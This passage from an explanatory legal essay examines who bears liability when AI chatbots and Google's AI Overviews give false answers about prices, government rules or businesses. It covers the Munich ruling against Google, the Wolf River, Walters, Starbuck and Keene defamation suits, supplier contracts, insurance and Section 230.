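The US Supreme Court applied this principle strictly in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired welder, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his federal disability pension. The office gave him an outdated rule, so he took on extra work, exceeded the current limit, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993. The court held that he couldn't recover them because the Constitution lets the government spend money only as Congress has authorized. Someone who relied on the same outdated answer from a federal chatbot today would also be unable to recover the lost payments.

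English law gives people somewhat more protection. A court may hold a public body to a clear promise, but generally not when keeping it would break a statute. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a case about tax advice, the court also required taxpayers to disclose all the relevant facts before relying on an official's answer. Someone who types a single sentence into GOV.UK Chat will rarely have disclosed them all. The chatbot wrongly told one user that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax, and that user would probably still owe the tax.

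Tax agencies can often cancel penalties when a taxpayer made an honest mistake. US law requires the Internal Revenue Service to cancel a penalty caused by its wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and supplied accurate information. But the regulation refers to advice from an officer or employee, so a chatbot's answer may not count.

The result can be particularly harsh when a chatbot misdescribes a law that protects other people. MyCity, New York City's former chatbot, gave The Markup wrong advice about tips. A restaurant owner who followed that advice might ask the city not to fine him, but he would have no good reason to keep the money, because his waiters never agreed to be bound by the chatbot's answers.

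Public bodies also do many things that no statute fixes in detail. If a city library's chatbot quotes $20 for a meeting room that rents for $30, the library can probably waive the other $10. That makes it much more like Alder Street Clinic than like a pension office, and it has less excuse for making the user pay for its error.

### Suppliers and insurers

Durman and colleagues warn that a company's risk can extend to AI systems run by outside providers. A customer will usually claim against the organization. If the organization has to compensate the customer, it may want the provider to share the cost, and will have to look at its contract with the provider.

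Standard chatbot supplier contracts typically promise no particular level of accuracy, make the customer responsible for checking output, and limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Some suppliers agree to cover copyright claims over a chatbot's output, but not losses from a wrong price. If Alder Street Clinic pays $100 a month for its chatbot, the limit would be $1,200. If the chatbot misquoted the price to 300 patients and the clinic gave up $20 on each, it would lose $6,000. It could recover at most a fifth of that, and only by showing that the supplier had broken the contract.

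A large company can negotiate better terms, such as a required score on a test using its own policies, access to all transcripts, and a deadline for fixing reported errors. Under the cheapest-cost-avoider approach, the supplier should pay if its software misreads a correct price list, and the clinic should pay if the list it supplied was out of date. Transcripts alone won't always show which of these happened, so the contract should also require the supplier to record which documents the chatbot retrieved.

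Insurance can spread the cost of a chatbot's mistake, but ordinary business policies may not cover it. In the United States, general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, while a customer who believed a wrong price has usually lost only money. Professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services, fits better if the policy doesn't exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability coverage.

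Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, back a policy that the Canadian company Armilla began selling in 2025. It covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, so it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy gives the insurer a reason to test the chatbot before covering it. But it offers little cover for the 5% of answers that were already expected to be wrong, and a claim the size of Moffatt's would fall below the deductible on many business policies.

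## When is the developer liable for misdescribing an organization?

A developer faces the most legal risk when its assistant falsely accuses an organization of fraud or a crime and repeats the accusation after a complaint. A German court has ordered Google to stop doing this, and several American lawsuits are under way. An organization is much less likely to win a case over a wrong price or closing date, even if the error drives away more customers.

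### The Munich judgment

Two publishing companies in Munich sell books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, when someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). Searching for both produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the signs of the supposed scam and what readers should do about it.

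The overview claimed that the publishers trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and kept changing names to avoid identification. It also linked them to unrelated companies. This looks like entity confusion, with complaints about those companies attributed to the publishers. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

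On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand to stop, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced much the same answer. Google asked them for more information on February 24.

In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28 in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making eight of the ten claims that the larger publisher had challenged. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for a preliminary injunction, which is a fast order to stop. German law doesn't require proof of carelessness or other fault for such an order.

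### Why the court treated the answer as Google's own

The case depended on whether Google had made the claims itself or had only helped people find what others had written. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate every page it links to. Google wanted the same rule for AI Overviews.

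The Munich court refused, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google's AI had also organized and worded the answer itself, and only Google controls how the AI works. The court added that people can manage without AI Overviews, since the ordinary links are still there.

Google could also have checked this answer fairly easily by comparing the overview with its sources, whereas a search engine may need to contact the people who wrote a linked page to find out whether it is true. The court noted that Google hadn't made this comparison even after the publishers complained. For this kind of error, the developer is probably also the cheapest cost avoider.

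The court was also concerned that the publishers would have nobody else to sue. The law firm had written nothing about them, so they couldn't ask it to take anything down. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a false claim that took some work to disprove could have stayed up indefinitely.

These arguments are strongest for fabrications and entity confusion. They are weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, because the business can take action against whoever runs the page, and comparing the overview with its source won't reveal an error. The court still held Google responsible for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because Google had reworded them and couldn't show that they were true.

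The court did not decide whether a developer has to check an answer before anyone complains. It didn't need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. The question matters a great deal to developers because handling complaints costs far less than checking every answer about every business.

### Why links and warnings didn't help

Google argued that sensible users can see the links, understand that the text comes from other websites, and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it.

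Readers can understand an AI Overview without opening its sources, and the court found nothing in this one to suggest that it might be wrong. The court also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google can't easily promote AI Overviews as a way to save time and then blame readers for not checking the sources. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* took a similar view of an airline's own chatbot.

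A more specific warning might have made a difference. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. It would have prevented most of the harm if it had been there in January.

### How far the order reaches

The order extends beyond Germany because the court relied on European Union rules under which other member states recognize its judgments, but it isn't worldwide. It covers only these claims about these two publishers, as they appeared in the January overviews. A bakery or clinic with the same problem would have to bring its own case, and another German judge could decide it differently.

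Google told the court that machine learning had since changed the text. The court found this insufficient because Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims came back, and it couldn't rule out that they would. The court was right to worry, given that the AI Overview about the Viridian Bookshop in Ohio became correct and then wrong again.

Google also argued that the claims had some basis because customers had complained online about missing subscriptions and poor service. After losing, it said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal and that the ruling wasn't yet final. No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

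### Frankfurt and Berlin

On September 10, 2025, a Frankfurt court considered a claim by plastic surgeons that an AI Overview had made false statements about medical procedures. The court ruled against them because it found that the text wasn't false when read as a whole, PPC Land reports.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct a business. Obstruction is a concept from competition law, which restricts what a dominant company may do to others. A business that relied on it might only have to show that the overview was wrong and unfairly hindered its trade, not that the overview had insulted it. The surgeons' case ended before the court had to decide how much hindrance is enough.

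A Berlin ruling will probably help Google more. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI texts mentioned its brands while pointing users to cheaper imitations. The court ruled on June 1 that Google hadn't used the trademarks itself. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two judgments, the texts largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them.

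The Berlin and Munich rulings seem reconcilable, as SKW Schwarz thinks, although The Decoder describes them as opposites. The question in trademark law is whether Google was using the names to sell something of its own, which has little to do with whether it made a false accusation. The facts also differed, since Google's AI had invented a connection in the Munich case but apparently nothing in the Berlin one.

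If higher courts adopt both rulings, developers will have a reason to keep their chatbots' answers close to the sources. This would discourage fabrications but do little about answers copied from outdated pages.

### Wolf River Electric

The strongest American case so far comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. In September 2024, its managers searched for the company on Google and read that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. Google's answer cited four sources, including a press release about legal action against other solar companies, but none of them mentioned Wolf River, according to PPC Land.

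Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint describes customers who canceled after reading the false story about a lawsuit, including one with a $150,000 contract. A nonprofit dropped projects worth about $174,000 for the same reason. Wolf River's chief executive said competitors had also used the story in their sales pitches.

The canceled contracts named in Wolf River's complaint were worth $388,000, according to PPC Land. Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The named contracts come to less than 2% of even the lowest figure. To recover the rest, Wolf River will have to estimate what it would have sold without the false answers, and Google can point to other reasons why people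 might not have bought solar panels.

Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But on November 11, 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a Google search still produced a claim about an attorney general's lawsuit.

The case has moved slowly. Google tried to transfer it to federal court, where large companies often prefer to defend themselves, but asked too late. It had 30 days from when it learned that more than $75,000 was at stake, and it learned this when Wolf River's letter about the $24.7 million arrived with the complaint. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. No later ruling appears to be public, so nobody has decided whether Google defamed the company. By comparison, the Munich publishers got their order about 16 weeks after their first complaint.

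### Walters, Starbuck and Keene

OpenAI won the best-known earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and read that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, was accused of embezzling money. The accusation was false, and the journalist neither believed nor published it.

Judge Tracie Cason held that a statement isn't defamatory if the reader doesn't take it as fact. She also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. Wolf River has a much stronger case on most of these points, because its customers believed Google and took their business elsewhere.

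The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI generated about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on *Walters*. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied the request on July 24, 2026. She noted that the Georgia judge in *Walters* had ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, whereas Starbuck's case had barely started, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

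This was a fairly easy test for Starbuck to pass. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck said, for example, that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot could easily have made that number up, but Adams accepted that it might be right. The ruling is little guide to whether Starbuck will win, but it lets him start seeking evidence from inside Google.

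In a similar case in federal court in Illinois, former FBI operative James Keene says Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google argued that its overviews were only a starting point for research and that it warned users about mistakes. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case continue and treated whether the warning had appeared as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Warnings may therefore still protect developers in the United States, but only if the developers can prove that the people who read the false statements also saw the warnings.

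### Whose fault is a false answer?

American defamation law requires some degree of fault, and the degree depends on who is suing. A public figure such as Starbuck has to prove "actual malice," meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A private person or business usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Most restaurants and clinics would count as private, though a famous chain might not.

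A language model can't be malicious or careless in the legal sense, so the plaintiff has to show what people at the company knew or should have known. Adams explains that the plaintiff must trace actual malice to the individuals responsible for the publication. When an AI Overview first accuses a business of fraud, probably nobody at Google knows about it. Walters could not prove fault just by showing that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invents things.

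A complaint can make malice easier to prove. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the false claims and reached people who could have stopped them, Google's failure to act could be evidence of malice. Keene says he first complained in May 2025 and that the false statements continued until late September 2026.

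A business that finds a false accusation should therefore send the developer a written complaint that quotes it, explains why it is false and includes proof. Typing a correction into the chatbot, as the owner of Anna Mae's did, may fix the answer, but it doesn't show that anyone at the developer knew about the correction.

Negligence is easier to prove, and a business might be able to prove it without having complained first. Wolf River can argue that a careful developer would have checked whether the cited pages mentioned the company before publishing an answer about a lawsuit. Google can reply that no check catches everything and that most of its answers are right. Courts haven't yet said how much checking is reasonable, and the standard will probably rise as automatic claim checkers improve.

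Liability can also depend on proof of loss. American courts can presume that some serious accusations, such as dishonesty in business, did harm. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who proves only negligence can't rely on this presumption, and it later limited that rule to matters of public concern. A lawsuit by an attorney general is probably such a matter. Wolf River may therefore have to prove either actual malice or its real losses, which is why the canceled contracts are so important to its case.

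### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. This is why a business usually can't sue Google for linking to a page that contains a false review. The protection doesn't apply to information the website helped create or develop.

Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) uses the question "what is the role of a lawyer?" to illustrate how difficult it is to decide who provided the information in an AI answer. An ordinary search returns a list of links, while an AI Overview adds a generated answer above them. A developer can argue that this answer only summarizes other people's pages, much like the short extracts search engines have always shown. But if no page says that the attorney general sued Wolf River, it's hard to see who other than Google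 provided that information.

An older case helps with answers that fall between these two. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. An assistant does something similar when it describes a restaurant's Wednesday special without mentioning the day, because the omission makes a true statement false. An assistant that copies an outdated price from a directory has a much better claim to protection.

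American courts haven't settled the question. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI text that goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, but the Court didn't rule on it. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it tried to have Starbuck's case dismissed, and it accepted for that request that an AI's output can be defamatory. Google could still raise the defense in another case. Section 230 isn't limited to defamation, so it could also defeat claims over misstated prices and closing dates.

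### Errors that don't damage a reputation

Defamation law protects an organization's reputation, but many costly errors do not damage it. If a chatbot wrongly says that a bakery is closing, customers don't think less of the bakery, but they do stop ordering cakes from it. An invented discount may even improve a restaurant's reputation until a customer asks for the discount.

Google's AI had also linked the Munich publishers to a debt collection business. The court didn't consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to prove it was false. They lost on this point because the sworn statement that had helped them on other points didn't mention the debt collection claim.

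A business in this position can try other laws, which have different requirements.

| Law | What the business has to show | False closing date | Invented discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious falsehood (United States, England) | A knowing, reckless or malicious falsehood that causes financial loss | Covered, but fault is hard to prove | Covered if the loss is provable |
| Deceptive trade practices laws (some US states) | A misleading statement, made in the course of business, that is likely to damage it | Uncertain | Possibly covered |
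| Section 824 of the German Civil Code | A false statement of fact that is likely to harm its trade, made at least carelessly | Probably covered | Uncertain |

Courts have applied injurious falsehood to a false report of closure before. In *Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892), a newspaper falsely reported that an engineering firm had gone out of business. The English Court of Appeal let the owner recover £120 for a general fall in trade, although he couldn't name the customers he had lost. But the jury had found that the newspaper didn't publish the report in good faith. A modern bookshop such as Viridian would have trouble proving the same about Google, which didn't know the shop was open when its AI first described it as closed. The bookshop owner's best argument would be that Google recklessly ignored a clear complaint.

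She would also have to prove her loss, even though the customers who stayed away are unlikely to have told her. American courts usually require evidence of specific lost sales or of a decline that nothing else explains, and a small shop's sales vary for many reasons. The business may be able to claim the reasonable cost of correcting the falsehood, which could include some staff time. But in the earlier example, Alder Street Clinic spent only $125 in wages dealing with a wrong price, which is less than a lawyer would charge to write the first letter.

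Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which Wolf River also relies on, may cover invented discounts because it prohibits false statements about the existence or amount of price reductions. A business likely to be harmed can ask a court to order the conduct stopped, without proving that it lost money or that anyone meant to deceive. However, the law exempts publishers who pass on information without knowing that it is deceptive, and it isn't clear whether that protects a developer. Other states have different laws, and Stefanina's is in Missouri.

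Other consumer laws fit less well because they mostly concern what a company says to sell something. The federal law on false advertising covers statements made in commercial advertising or promotion, and an AI Overview about a pizzeria usually doesn't promote anything Google sells. EU rules on unfair commercial practices mainly protect consumers from misleading traders. A regulator could perhaps argue that false answers make Google's own service misleading, but a restaurant would struggle to use these rules to get an answer corrected.

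German law comes closest to covering a false closing date. Section 824 applies to false statements of fact that endanger a business's credit or otherwise harm its trade, even if the developer was only careless. A bookshop could easily prove that it was open. A developer that didn't know the statement was false can avoid paying damages by showing that it or its users had a legitimate interest in the information, so the shop has reason to report the error promptly. A court can order the developer to stop making the statement even if it wasn't at fault. The section is less certain to cover an invented discount, because German courts use it mainly to protect a company's economic standing, which a false offer of cheap pizza doesn't obviously lower.

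The competition-law argument from Frankfurt could apply to both kinds of error, but only against a developer that dominates its market. Google is much more likely to meet that condition in search than a small chatbot company is.

Customers who believe a wrong answer have little legal protection. Air Canada was selling a flight to the passenger its chatbot misled, whereas Google sells nothing to someone who reads an AI Overview about a clinic. American courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for errors in general information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer is more like the book's author than its publisher, but a patient who wastes a morning because of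 a wrong price is unlikely to sue.

### Would liability make assistants stop naming small businesses?

Developers could respond to these risks by having their chatbots say less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A new restaurant with few reviews, or a bakery that shares its name with another, would then lose customers because of a rule meant to protect it.

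Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) raises the possibility that companies will withdraw AI services more widely. If a higher court upholds the Munich ruling, Google could remove AI Overviews from Germany and keep its ordinary search results. Chatbot companies would find it harder to remove only their generated answers, because those answers are their whole product, so some might leave countries whose courts rule the same way.

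The concern is reasonable because a developer gains very little from naming any one small business. Suppose an answer that names a clinic earns the developer one cent, one such answer in 10,000 contains a falsehood that could lead to a claim, and each such falsehood costs the developer $500 on average. The expected cost is five cents per answer, so the developer would do better to leave the clinic out.

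The result changes if liability starts only after a complaint. Suppose the developer then fixes 49 out of 50 errors in time. The expected cost of claims falls to a tenth of a cent, and handling a complaint about every error, at $20 each, would add a fifth of a cent. Naming the clinic would be worthwhile again. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the question that the Munich court left open matters to small businesses as well as developers.

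The Munich publishers' case also counts against the prediction. After they complained, Google's AI kept naming them and added that users shouldn't confuse them with the other company, which was more useful than silence. This is only one example, and Google was facing a lawsuit. But when Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, the court found that it hadn't supported the claim with evidence.

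A developer can also have the assistant leave out only the risky part of an answer. If the assistant finds no page that connects Wolf River with a lawsuit, it can give the company's address and services without mentioning a lawsuit. Leaving out prices and opening hours is a greater loss, because these are often what the user wants to know. But the assistant can still link to the clinic's price list, which takes the patient only a few seconds to open.

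Small businesses were missing from AI answers long before the Munich ruling. Assistants never recommended most of the venues in Pitenin's Bali audit. Liability could lead them to leave out even more small businesses, but nobody seems to have measured whether assistants in Germany have named fewer businesses since May. A researcher could test this by asking assistants the same questions about small firms in Germany and in a country without such a ruling, then again after the appeal.
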